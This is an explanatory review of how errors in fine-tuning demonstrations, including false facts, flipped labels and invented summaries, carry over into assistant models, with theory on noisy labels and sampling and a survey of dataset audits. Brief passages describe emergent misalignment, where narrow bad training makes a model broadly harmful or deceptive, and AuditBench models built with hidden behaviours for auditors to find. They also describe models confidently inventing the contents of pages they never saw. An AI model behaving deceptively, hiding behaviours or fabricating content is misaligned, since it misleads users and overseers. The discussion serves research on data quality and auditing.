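# How errors in demonstration data affect the behaviour of fine-tuned assistants

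## What demonstration data are and how errors enter them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a language model, a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers turn it into an assistant partly by training it on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with an answer the model should imitate. In 2022 a demonstration dataset might hold thousands of answers from hired writers. By 2026 it can hold millions, many of them written by other language models.

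Many of the answers in demonstration data contain false facts, arithmetic mistakes, broken formatting, or claims about a document that the prompt never included. Training on them can make the assistant repeat the mistakes or change its behaviour in ways that are harder to trace. The most important questions are which errors a model learns most readily, and how far developers can prevent these effects by cleaning the data before training or reverse them by repairing the model afterwards.

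### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model processes web pages, code and scientific papers and learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six open models from start to finish. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens and credits this stage with most of the model's knowledge.

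A pretrained model has knowledge but does not reliably respond with just an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then runs on, as text on the web does. It goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI note that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks.

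Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the gap. It continues the training of a pretrained model on demonstrations, raising the probability of the demonstrated answers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines it as minimising a loss summed over a set of prompt–response pairs, and *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) writes that loss out token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens it is

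$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives the $t$-th token of the demonstrated answer, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the lower a token's probability, the more it adds. Training adjusts the weights to make unlikely demonstrated tokens more likely.

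The sum covers only the answer. *Command A* (Cohere, 2025) describes masking out the prompt's part of the loss, which is common practice. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports fine-tuning on 44.5 billion tokens of conversation, of which 27.0 billion counted towards the loss. The prompt still matters because every probability in the formula depends on it. For example, if a preprocessing script cuts an article short, an accurate answer about the missing part becomes an example of asserting something the text does not support.

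The formula has no term for whether $y$ is correct. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) examined errors in several public datasets, including Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model. In one Alpaca demonstration, the task is to find the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The answer correctly gives the sum as 34, but then divides it by 5 and gets 6.4 instead of 6.8. Almost every token in that answer is worth imitating, but the loss is computed the same way for the wrong digit as for the rest.

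Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives probability 0.90 to "8" and 0.05 to "4" at the last digit. A correct demonstration, ending in "8", would have a loss of $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$, while the faulty one, ending in "4", has a loss of $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Training raises the score of the demonstrated token in proportion to one minus its current probability, which is 0.95 for the faulty example and 0.10 for the correct one. So when the model already gives the right answer a high probability, a wrong demonstration changes it more than a correct one does. This is the effect of one update on one example, and thousands of correct sums elsewhere in the data may counteract it.

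Developers also usually train on the data more than once. Chang and colleagues made three passes and Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen, and each pass repeats the errors along with the rest of the data.

### Where the answers come from

The choice of demonstrations is the only means by which SFT can favour true answers, so it matters who or what produced them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues sort datasets by origin into human-written, model-generated and converted ones. Each type has its own typical errors.

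The standard early example of human-written demonstration data comes from Ouyang and colleagues. They used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors and built a fine-tuning set of some 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors and from OpenAI's customers. The prompts covered fiction, summaries, factual questions and many other tasks, and nobody is an expert in all of these. A tired contractor may misremember a date, or explain a medical term they only half understand. Contractors also disagree about what makes a good answer. When they ranked model outputs later in the project, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

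Model-generated data come from a teacher, a language model that writes answers for another model to learn from. Alpaca's data came from repeatedly showing a teacher a few sample demonstrations and asking for a new one. A teacher seldom makes the errors that fatigue causes in human writers, but it does make up facts. One Alpaca prompt asks for a summary of a New York Times article and supplies only a web address. The teacher could not open the page, yet the recorded answer names the article and describes its contents. This is a hallucination, a specific claim stated as fact that neither the source nor real-world evidence supports.

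A true answer from a teacher model can also become false when the student model repeats it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes how Meta collected answers from its larger Muse Spark model and removed those that revealed which model had written them. Training on those answers might have taught the student to identify itself as Muse Spark.

Converted datasets begin as labelled collections that researchers built for an earlier purpose, such as sentence pairs marked as paraphrases or not. Someone writes a template that turns each entry into an instruction with an answer, and a script applies it to the whole collection. Super-NaturalInstructions, one of the datasets that Weber-Genzel and colleagues inspected, contains 1,616 tasks made this way. In one task, a passage explains how twins can have two different biological fathers, the question is whether a woman can produce such twins, and the demonstrated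 answer is "No". A template that turned the stored label for "yes" into "No" would produce this error in every entry with that label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues observe that errors in converted datasets often affect a large share of a task's examples.

### Random errors, systematic errors, and correct answers that still cause trouble

How an error is spread over the data may matter more than how bad it is. A random error follows no pattern across prompts, as when a writer mistypes the boiling point of ethanol once but the other boiling points in the dataset are right. A systematic error recurs whenever a recognisable kind of prompt appears. The flipped yes/no label is systematic if it affects every question in its task, because the format of the question then predicts the wrong answer.

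Engineers make a similar distinction between the mistakes of a finished system. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) defines systematic errors by their common cause and notes that a single repair can therefore remove many of them. In training data, the pattern of the errors matters more than their cause. If one careless writer gives fifty wrong answers on fifty unrelated subjects, the errors share a cause, but the prompts contain no cue from which a model could learn when to answer wrongly, so the errors count as random here. A single example does not always show which kind of error it contains. A teacher's miscalculated average looks like a slip, but it is part of a systematic error if the teacher gets most averages wrong.

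Accurate demonstrations can still teach the wrong thing. Suppose a contractor correctly gives the year a village library opened, but that fact was absent from the model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning then trains the model to produce a precise year that it had no basis for producing. Such a fact is called an unknown fact, relative to that model, and researchers have separately tested the worry that training on many of them encourages guessing. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) describes a related case, in which the demonstration gives the right answer but the base model (the model before fine-tuning) assigns a high probability to a wrong one. These confident mistakes tend to resist correction. Checking demonstrations against an encyclopaedia will therefore miss part of the problem, because whether an example is suitable depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

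### What it means for an error to propagate

Researchers say that errors in the data "propagate" into the model, and they mean at least four different things by it.

In the simplest case, the model copies the specific mistake or malformation it saw in the data. *AuditBench* (2026), a project that builds models with hidden behaviours so that others can practise finding them, gives an example. Some of its models kept writing the user's next message as well as their own reply. The researchers traced this to a bug: in 11.2% of training pairs, on average, the target text was a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. After they corrected the data and retrained, the share of flagged responses in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, which makes the cause unusually certain. The bug was in data for KTO, a method that trains on answers marked as desirable or undesirable, so the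 figures do not carry over directly to SFT.

Errors may also lower accuracy in general. A model trained on bad arithmetic might get more sums wrong, including sums that appear nowhere in its data. A benchmark can easily measure such a drop, but attributing it to errors requires a second training run on the same data without them. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI found in *Olmo 3* that further fine-tuning their model on reasoning from another capable model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. They took this as a sign that their model had little more to gain from imitation, and did not blame errors in the reasoning.

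A model may instead learn a habit from the invented newspaper summary, such as answering any prompt that contains a link with a confident account of a page it has not opened. The false sentences it writes need not appear in the training data, so a search for copied text would not find them. The habit would show up only on prompts that the model should answer with "I can't see that."

The last meaning is a change in behaviour on subjects unrelated to the faulty examples. Its best-known form is emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful or deceptive after training on bad answers in one narrow field. Such side effects are hard to predict from the data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) presents a test in which an AI auditor receives a set of prompts and answers and must predict what surprising changes, if any, fine-tuning on them would cause.

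A dataset can do badly in one of these respects and well in another, so finding no loss of accuracy does not rule out a new habit of guessing.

### Fine-tuning among the other stages of training

SFT is rarely the only training a model gets after pretraining. Lambert names two other families of methods: preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has the model attempt problems and reinforces whatever passes an automatic check, such as a unit test for code. Ouyang and colleagues started with SFT, then trained a model of human preferences and used reinforcement learning against it. Chang and colleagues also start with SFT, the first of their eight stages, and treat it as building the broad ability that later stages refine.

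Other laboratories order the training stages differently. The K2 Team trained its largest model with reinforcement learning first and SFT last, using 330 billion tokens of SFT to fix remaining weaknesses. It used no reinforcement learning on its two mid-sized models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as a loop: SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on the model's best outputs, then reinforcement learning again. The order matters because stages after SFT can train a mistake away, at least where an automatic check can catch it. If SFT comes last, no later stage can correct the mistake. In a loop, the model's own undetected mistakes can become demonstrations for the next round.

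Much of the demonstration data in these recipes is now model-generated, though Meta's team still mixes in human-written data. Chang and colleagues used 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, commissioned no new human annotation, and list many models that had written answers in those datasets. Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.27 million examples for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with answers largely from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. How much such answers are checked depends on the subject. Ettinger and colleagues ran test cases on newly generated code and used automatic verifiers on answers to prompts with exact formatting constraints. For open-ended chat, which allows no comparable test, they relied on filters for faults such as repetition, unfinished reasoning and unsuitable topics.

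The K2 Team went furthest in tolerating mistakes. Most of its demonstrations are trajectories, step-by-step records of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 working through tasks. For the first 280 billion tokens of SFT on the largest model, the team trained on all the trajectories without checking whether their outcomes were correct. For the final 50 billion, it trained again on only the correct ones while reducing the size of each update. One reason to keep a failed trajectory is that many of its steps can be sensible. The procedure also appears to depend on correct examples seen last outweighing wrong ones seen earlier.

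## What theory predicts when a model imitates flawed examples

A model that fits its demonstrations perfectly gives wrong answers as often as the demonstrations do. This follows from the SFT loss. Suppose a prompt occurs many times in the data, and a share $q(y)$ of its demonstrations give the answer $y$. If the model gives that answer probability $p(y)$, its average loss on the prompt is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p)$$

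The entropy $H(q)$ measures how much the demonstrated answers vary, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities $p$ are from the answers' shares $q$ in the data. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when $p = q$. If 30% of the demonstrated answers to a question are wrong, a model that always answers it correctly has a higher loss than one that errs 30% of the time.

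Most prompts in a real dataset occur only once, so the argument applies to any group of prompts that the model treats alike. The model achieves the lowest loss on such a group by matching the mix of answers in it.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to data written by several people, whom it calls experts. It assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any set of probabilities, and experts who all answer the same range of prompts. Under these assumptions, the trained model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score cannot exceed that of the best expert. Any improvement on the best expert has to come from something other than imitation, possibly the procedure that picks an answer from the model's probabilities.

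### How sampling removes errors or multiplies them

The main setting of that procedure is the temperature, $T$, which reshapes the probabilities before a random draw:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely answers, and as $T$ approaches zero the procedure always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding). Language models apply the formula to one token at a time, but the effect is easier to follow with whole answers.

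Suppose 70% of the demonstrated answers to a kind of question are right, and three different wrong answers make up 10% each. A model that has matched this distribution is wrong 30% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares each probability, giving 0.49 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. These add up to 0.52, so the right answer's share is 0.49/0.52, or about 94%. Greedy decoding always gives the right answer, so a user who sees only greedy answers will never see the errors the model has learned.

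The same 30% error rate can have a different effect when the errors are concentrated in one type of question. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 demonstrations, and its 300 wrong answers all concern successive percentage changes, such as a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. Each wrong answer adds the two percentages, which in this example gives no overall change, although the price has dropped by 4%. If the dataset has 400 such questions, 75% of them have the wrong answer. The wording of these prompts sets them apart, so the model can learn separate probabilities for them. At temperature 0.5, the wrong method's share rises from 75% to 0.75²/(0.75² + 0.25²), or 90%, and under greedy decoding the model uses it every time.

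| Sampling | Wrong answers, errors scattered | Wrong answers to percentage questions, errors clustered there |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 30% | 75% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 6% | 90% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

When the errors are clustered, a model using greedy decoding gets all 400 percentage questions wrong, although only 300 of the demonstrations were wrong. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct.

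When answers are longer, the most likely string of words can be wrong even if the right answer has most of the probability. Suppose writers word the right answer in fourteen ways, each making up 5% of the examples, and always word one wrong answer the same way, making up 10%. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer 70% of the probability, but its most likely string is the wrong answer. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, may or may not produce that string, depending on where the wordings diverge. This problem matters little for numbers and yes/no answers, but it may matter a good deal for explanations.

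### How many wrong labels learning can survive

A simpler form of this problem arises in classification, where a model chooses from a fixed list of labels, when some labels in the training data are wrong. In 1988 Angluin and Laird analysed the case of two labels, where each training label is flipped at random with the same probability. Learning is possible if that probability is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it they are wrong more often than right.

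*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows "yes" and "no" labels to have different error rates. Here $\rho_+$ is the share of true "yes" cases recorded as "no", and $\rho_-$ is the share of true "no" cases recorded as "yes". The paper's condition is $\rho_+ + \rho_- < 1$. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) explains that this means the recorded labels still correlate positively with the true ones.

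The condition guarantees that the data contain enough information to recover the truth, but plain imitation may still fail to recover it. Natarajan and colleagues show that a model with the fewest errors on the noisy labels answers "yes" only when the true probability of "yes" exceeds

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - \rho_-}{1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-}$$

When the two rates are equal, this threshold is one half, as it should be. If annotators miss 40% of the true "yes" cases and never make the opposite mistake, it rises to 0.83. If they miss 60%, it rises to 1.25, which no probability can exceed, so the model always answers "no" even though the rates satisfy the condition. To correct this, Natarajan and colleagues propose weighting the two labels differently in the loss, which ordinary SFT does not do. Their guarantee also weakens as the error rates rise, because one of its terms is proportional to $1/(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)$,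 which is 1 for clean data and 5 when both rates are 40%.

With more than two possible answers, the limit on the error rate is higher. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, consider tasks with $K$ labels, in which each input has one true label and the error rate may vary from input to input. Given enough data, ordinary training that ignores the noise can approach perfect accuracy as long as the right label is the most common one for every kind of input. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels, this holds for error rates below $(K-1)/K$, which is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten. For the question with four possible answers, the limit would be 75%.

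Noise below the limit still increases the amount of data needed. Zhu and colleagues compare the right label's lead over other labels in the noisy data with its lead in the true distribution. In the 70/10/10/10 example, the ratio is 0.6. Their error bound has a term proportional to $1/(0.6\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ examples, so the same guarantee takes about 2.8 times as much data as it would with clean answers.

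When the most common label is wrong, more of the same data does not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can do well across all such problems using only the noisy labels and no further assumptions. If most examples in a dataset make the same error, such as adding up percentages, the developer would have to get the correction from outside the dataset.

Zhu and colleagues studied how often real errors are of this kind, using a set of small photographs in which 40% of the human labels were wrong. They estimated that a wrong label was the most common one for at most 4% of the images, so most of the wrong labels were on images for which the correct label was still the most common. Photographs of ten familiar kinds of object are a favourable case, though, and the same may not be true of medical advice or tax law.

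### Models that outperform the people they imitate

If sampling can cancel scattered errors, a model should be able to beat everyone it imitates. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 50-million-parameter models on human chess games from Lichess, a free online server, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The training text contained only moves and results, without the rules or a picture of the board. The models then played against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at several levels of difficulty.

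At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The proofs use a slightly different temperature formula from the one above, but both approach greedy decoding as the temperature falls.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. According to Stockfish's evaluations, the low temperature raised the 1000-rated model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This would make sense if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but blunder in different ways, because their most common move would then be sounder than any one player's play.

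A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because in common positions these players chose less varied moves than those in the lower-rated datasets. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but 1500-rated players may share mistakes that a vote among them cannot correct. This explanation fits the measurements, but the experiment did not vary diversity separately from skill.

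The proofs depend on strong assumptions about the errors. One assumes that a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes replaces it with a random one. Another assumes that each expert is right in one area and guesses at random in the others. Both also assume that the experts see the same inputs and that chance decides which of them answers. Chess does not fully meet these assumptions, because most positions after about the fifteenth move are unique. The model has to pool what players did in similar positions, and an assistant would have to do the same with similar prompts.

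The same effect appears with factual statements. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that the language model GPT-2 could not already know them. They then simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. After fine-tuning on paragraphs from all the experts, GPT-2 completed more than 80% of the facts correctly with greedy decoding, because the experts' false beliefs varied so much that the correct answer was usually the most common one. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed near a single expert's 20%.

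Abreu and colleagues point out that people who are not experts often share misconceptions, so their errors seldom cancel out this neatly. They describe another way for a model to do better than its sources, which requires people to write mostly about what they know. If lawyers answer most of the legal questions, the legal answers in the data will be better than the average writer's, even when the public shares a false belief about the law. Assigning prompts to contractors without regard to their knowledge would remove this advantage.

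Errors in model-generated data can be random or systematic. A teacher model that usually solves a problem but occasionally gets it wrong is like the single expert with random errors, and a student using greedy decoding could surpass it. A teacher that has learned a wrong method for percentages repeats that method in thousands of demonstrations. Adding a second teacher helps only if it hasn't learned the same wrong method, which is doubtful when both were trained on much the same web pages.

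### Early learning and later memorisation

The argument so far applies to a model that pools similar examples. A large network can also tell individual examples apart and memorise the answer to each, so that correct answers to similar examples no longer outweigh the wrong ones. Whether this happens depends partly on how long training lasts.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that this order arises even in a linear model. It arises because, as described earlier, each example is weighted by one minus the probability the model assigns to its answer.

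Suppose a pattern has two possible labels, and 70 examples of it have the right label while 30 have the wrong one. At the start the model gives each label probability 0.5. The right examples pull with a combined strength of $70 \times 0.5 = 35$ and the wrong ones with $30 \times 0.5 = 15$, so the probability of the right label rises. As it rises, each right example pulls less and each wrong one pulls more. When it reaches 0.7 the two pulls are equal, at $70 \times 0.3 = 21$ and $30 \times 0.7 = 21$, and the model has matched the distribution of labels in the data. From then on it can reduce the loss only by memorising details that separate one example from another, such as a name that appears in a single prompt.

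Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits after giving 40% of the training images a random wrong label. Accuracy on new images peaked at 96.5% around the fifth epoch (pass through the data). At that point the network still gave the true digit for nearly 96% of the mislabelled training images. It began memorising the wrong labels around the twelfth epoch. By epoch 200 it reproduced 98% of them, and its accuracy on new images had fallen to 65.9%.

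This final figure is close to the 60% of labels that were right. The pattern was similar at other error rates, with accuracies of 85.5% when 20% of the labels were wrong and 43.0% when 60% were. The errors still appeared in the network's answers, even though it gave its most likely answer each time and the 40% error rate was far below the 90% limit for ten labels. This happened because the limit applies to a learner that pools its examples, and this network had gone on to fit them one by one.

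Memorised errors do not always spread to new prompts. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on four-digit addition with 5% of the sums wrong. By step 4,000 the model gave correct answers even to the training sums whose labels were wrong. After step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced them almost perfectly while still solving nearly all new sums. Du and colleagues could often read the correct answer from a middle layer, before the memorised one replaced it in the last layers. They deliberately used a low error rate, and expect performance on new sums to collapse at some higher rate.

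Some evidence suggests that pretrained language models learn in the same order. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work by Tänzer and colleagues in which BERT, fine-tuned on faulty labels, went through phases of fitting, settling and memorising. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning against an answer key, correct answers become more likely early in training, even for problems where the key is wrong.

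This order does not always hold. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on addition modulo 113, a form of clock arithmetic, and found that the networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than right ones at the very start. They saw the same with handwritten digits. Both experiments used the whole dataset for each update, while SFT normally uses small batches, so the result may not carry over. They also found that a network trained on 80% wrong answers had learned the correct rule internally. They recovered nearly perfect accuracy by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights. A model may therefore contain what it needs to answer correctly even when its answers are wrong.

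The number of epochs affects the cost of training and can also affect how many errors a model memorises. With the same data, Amazon's three epochs and OpenAI's sixteen could lead a model to memorise quite different numbers of errors. The epoch counts from digit recognition do not apply directly to larger models, which memorise faster. Stopping early also does little about systematic errors, because a wrong method that recurs in hundreds of prompts is a shared pattern that the model can learn early.

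### What experiments can test and what the theory omits

Experimenters can test much of this by planting errors in the demonstration data. Scattered errors should do little harm at first, then cause a steep fall in accuracy once wrong answers start to outnumber right ones. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of prompt, accuracy on those prompts should fall with far fewer errors in total. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports an early result consistent with this, in which 20% wrong labels lowered accuracy by 3.4 points when the errors were random and by 7.4 points when each label had a fixed, easily confused replacement.

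Changing the temperature is a more distinctive test, which requires no retraining. Lowering it should make scattered errors disappear but make a systematic error more frequent. Training for extra epochs should bring out scattered errors that greedy decoding had hidden. At equal error rates, data from several writers with different weaknesses should produce a better model than data from one writer.

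These predictions all assume that the fine-tuning data is the model's only source of knowledge. A pretrained model has already been trained on many correct statements about percentages, and a few hundred bad demonstrations may not outweigh them. In a similar result with images, Zhu and colleagues found that a simple classifier built on a pretrained network's features kept its accuracy as the share of wrong labels grew, while a deep network trained directly on those labels did not. Pretraining may also supply the same misconception as the demonstrations, which would make it harder for correct examples elsewhere in the data to correct it. The theorems do not establish which effect is stronger.

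They also leave out what a model may infer about the speaker. Web text comes from careful and careless writers, and predicting it well requires some estimate of who is writing. The chess models' internal representations, for instance, contained information about the identity of the players. One way to express this is to split the model's probabilities over possible speakers $s$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, s)$$

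Fine-tuning on bad percentage answers can lower the loss by changing how every speaker the model can imitate handles percentages, or by making a careless speaker more probable, which would also affect answers about history and medicine. Both changes can fit the demonstrations equally well, and the loss then favours neither, because it covers only the prompts in the data.

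## Audits of model-generated and converted datasets

In theory, a model learns an error when wrong answers outnumber right ones for some recognisable kind of prompt. Someone has to read a real dataset to find out whether this happens in it. Published audits of model-generated and converted data report error rates from a few per cent to about half, but the auditors counted different things, and a rate alone does not show whether the errors recur in one kind of prompt.

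### How DONKII's annotators compared examples

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had three expert annotators compare examples in pairs. For Super-NaturalInstructions, each pair consisted of a task as its contributor first uploaded it and the same task after the project's final peer review. For Alpaca, the team took 300 examples that were missing from AlpacaDataCleaned, a version that volunteers had corrected by hand and with automatic rules, and matched each with the cleaned example whose wording was most similar. The annotators did not know which example in a pair came from the corrected version, and they recorded an error only when all three agreed after discussion.

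The discussion changed some verdicts, because even experts overlooked important details at first. It also prevents anyone from calculating how often the three would have agreed independently. The rules favoured leniency, so doubtful cases counted as ties, as did differences in layout or taste. One rule gave the example of a prompt asking for the most popular song released so far in 2020. "Blinding Lights" is acceptable because popularity can be measured in several ways, but "The Box" is wrong because it came out in 2019.

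The errors fall into six categories. In the table, the examples of incorrect output and formatting come from Super-NaturalInstructions and the others from Alpaca.

| Category | Example | Clear errors in the Alpaca sample |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | A question offers options A to D, and the answer is "1" | 13 |
| Facts and arithmetic | The answer gives the average of 10, 12 and 15 as 12.67 (it is 12.33) | 14 |
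| Noise | An essay prompt has "No input required." in the field for source text | 77 |
| Underspecified input | The prompt asks for a tweet about an article but supplies only the words "The article"; the answer announces the rescue of 63 bears | 13 |
| Model–modality mismatch | A short description stands in for a table of 500 incomes; the answer gives a mean of $50,000 | 29 |
| Formatting | "I decide togotothe tidepool" | 0 |

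More than half of the 146 Alpaca errors are noise, such as leftover placeholder text. Annotators were told to judge only the answer, since nobody knew whether a messy prompt with a good answer does any harm, but to make an exception for technical noise. Without that exception, the total could fall by as much as half. Only 14 errors are wrong facts or calculations. Three times as many examples lack something the model would need, such as an article, a table or a web browser, and many of their answers contain made-up content in its place.

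Volunteers had already removed or changed all 300 of the sampled examples, so the 146 errors do not measure Alpaca's overall error rate. They mostly confirm that the volunteers had good reason to intervene.

In Super-NaturalInstructions, at least one answer had changed during the final review in 455 of the 1,613 tasks that the team could download. The annotators agreed on a clear fault in only 17 of these. They required at least 90% of a task's changed examples to contain an error, so a template that spoiled half of them would not have counted. Errors that the reviewers missed also left no change to compare, so more than 17 tasks may have been faulty before the review. The team collected 585 faulty examples from the 17 tasks, of which 64 had broken formatting and nearly all the rest had incorrect outputs. Contributors have since corrected these faults.

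Weber-Genzel and colleagues also examined a third dataset, the Public Pool of Prompts, and found faults including blank answers. The 12,237 faulty examples they list for it are ones they planted to test error-detection methods.

### Error rates near 50% in early datasets

Alpaca followed the method of an earlier model-generated dataset, Self-Instruct. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) notes that the papers on Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions, a similar early dataset, both reported error rates close to 50% in their own data.

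Das and colleagues then read 200 random examples from each of these datasets, and 200 each from AlpacaDataCleaned and a dataset with GPT-4 answers. They marked instructions that nobody could follow, inputs that did not fit the instruction, and answers that were wrong or did not match the request. Questions with a specific answer had more errors than open-ended ones. Part of this gap may come from the auditing, since it is easier to show that a date is wrong than that a poem is bad.

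These figures are for teacher models from around 2022 and 2023. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a rate near 50% is a poor guide to data generated in 2026.

### Audits of newer datasets

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 533,888 medical questions with answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One clinician read 60 items from an earlier version and rejected ten. Six items contained a factual error and four contained an unsafe recommendation. The team then regenerated answers that had been cut short and dropped items whose answers never matched the recorded label.

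*SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a much larger check, in which 160 physicians reviewed 362,130 medical questions with reasoning and answers over two months. They kept 311,088 (86%), each approved by at least two clinicians. If the physicians shared the work equally, each gave nearly 3,900 approvals, or about 90 per working day, which leaves only a few minutes for each item.

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to write programming-contest problems and their solutions. In a human audit of 150 tasks from their SFT data, 12.7% had a wrong solution and 10% had a problem that was not well defined.

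*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks, for tests that reject correct repairs. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked all 2,265 usable tasks. To confirm a suspected fault, they had to write an alternative repair and show that it failed the tests. They found such tests in 1,091 tasks, or 48%. If a developer uses these tests to select demonstrations, this fault excludes correct repairs but does not let incorrect ones in.

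*RREDCoT* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of open-rs, a collection of about 7,000 maths problems, found an error rate of 15, presumably per cent. The errors included many wrong reference answers. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), people reviewed 100 families of logic puzzles, each generated by a program written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The answers were acceptable in 90 families, and 85 were usable overall.

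*Agent-R²* (2026) concerns office work such as data analysis and reports. Its auditors checked whether the questions in each example matched the workflow they were based on. The questions matched only partially in 14 of 100 examples, for instance because a question used a descriptive calculation where the workflow called for a causal analysis.

| Audit | Who judged | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
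| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, medicine | One clinician | 60 items | 16.7% rejected, 10% with factual errors |
| *SafeMed-R1*, medicine | 160 physicians | 362,130 items | 14% not kept |
| Wu and colleagues, code | Human auditors | 150 tasks | 12.7% with a wrong solution |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, code | Two families of models, running code | 2,265 tasks | 48% with tests that may reject a correct repair |
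| *RREDCoT*, mathematics | Manual inspection | Not specified | Error rate of 15, presumably per cent |
| *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, logic | Human auditors | 100 puzzle families | 10% with unacceptable answers |
| *Agent-R²*, office work | Manual inspection | 100 examples | 14% only partly matching the workflow |

Most audits that checked whether answers were correct found error rates between 10% and 15%. This agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the teams covered different subjects, applied different standards and took their samples at different stages.

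### Who decides what counts as an error

One prompt in AlpacaDataCleaned asks for a description of a photo but includes no photo. In the answer, the model says it cannot view photos and asks the user to describe the photo. Das and colleagues count this example as faulty because nobody could follow the instruction. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for missing input instead of inventing it, which would make this answer a good one to imitate.

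Definitions of an error also go out of date. Weber-Genzel and colleagues treated any prompt that needs a web browser as an error because they assumed a text-only model. Many assistants can now open links, so the same prompt may be suitable for them, although an invented summary of the page would still be a bad answer.

Medical experts disagree about safety in particular. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues drew their test cases from a platform where clinicians compare pairs of medical answers. When the clinicians judged which answer was safer, their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second clinician might therefore have judged different recommendations unsafe among the 60 items.

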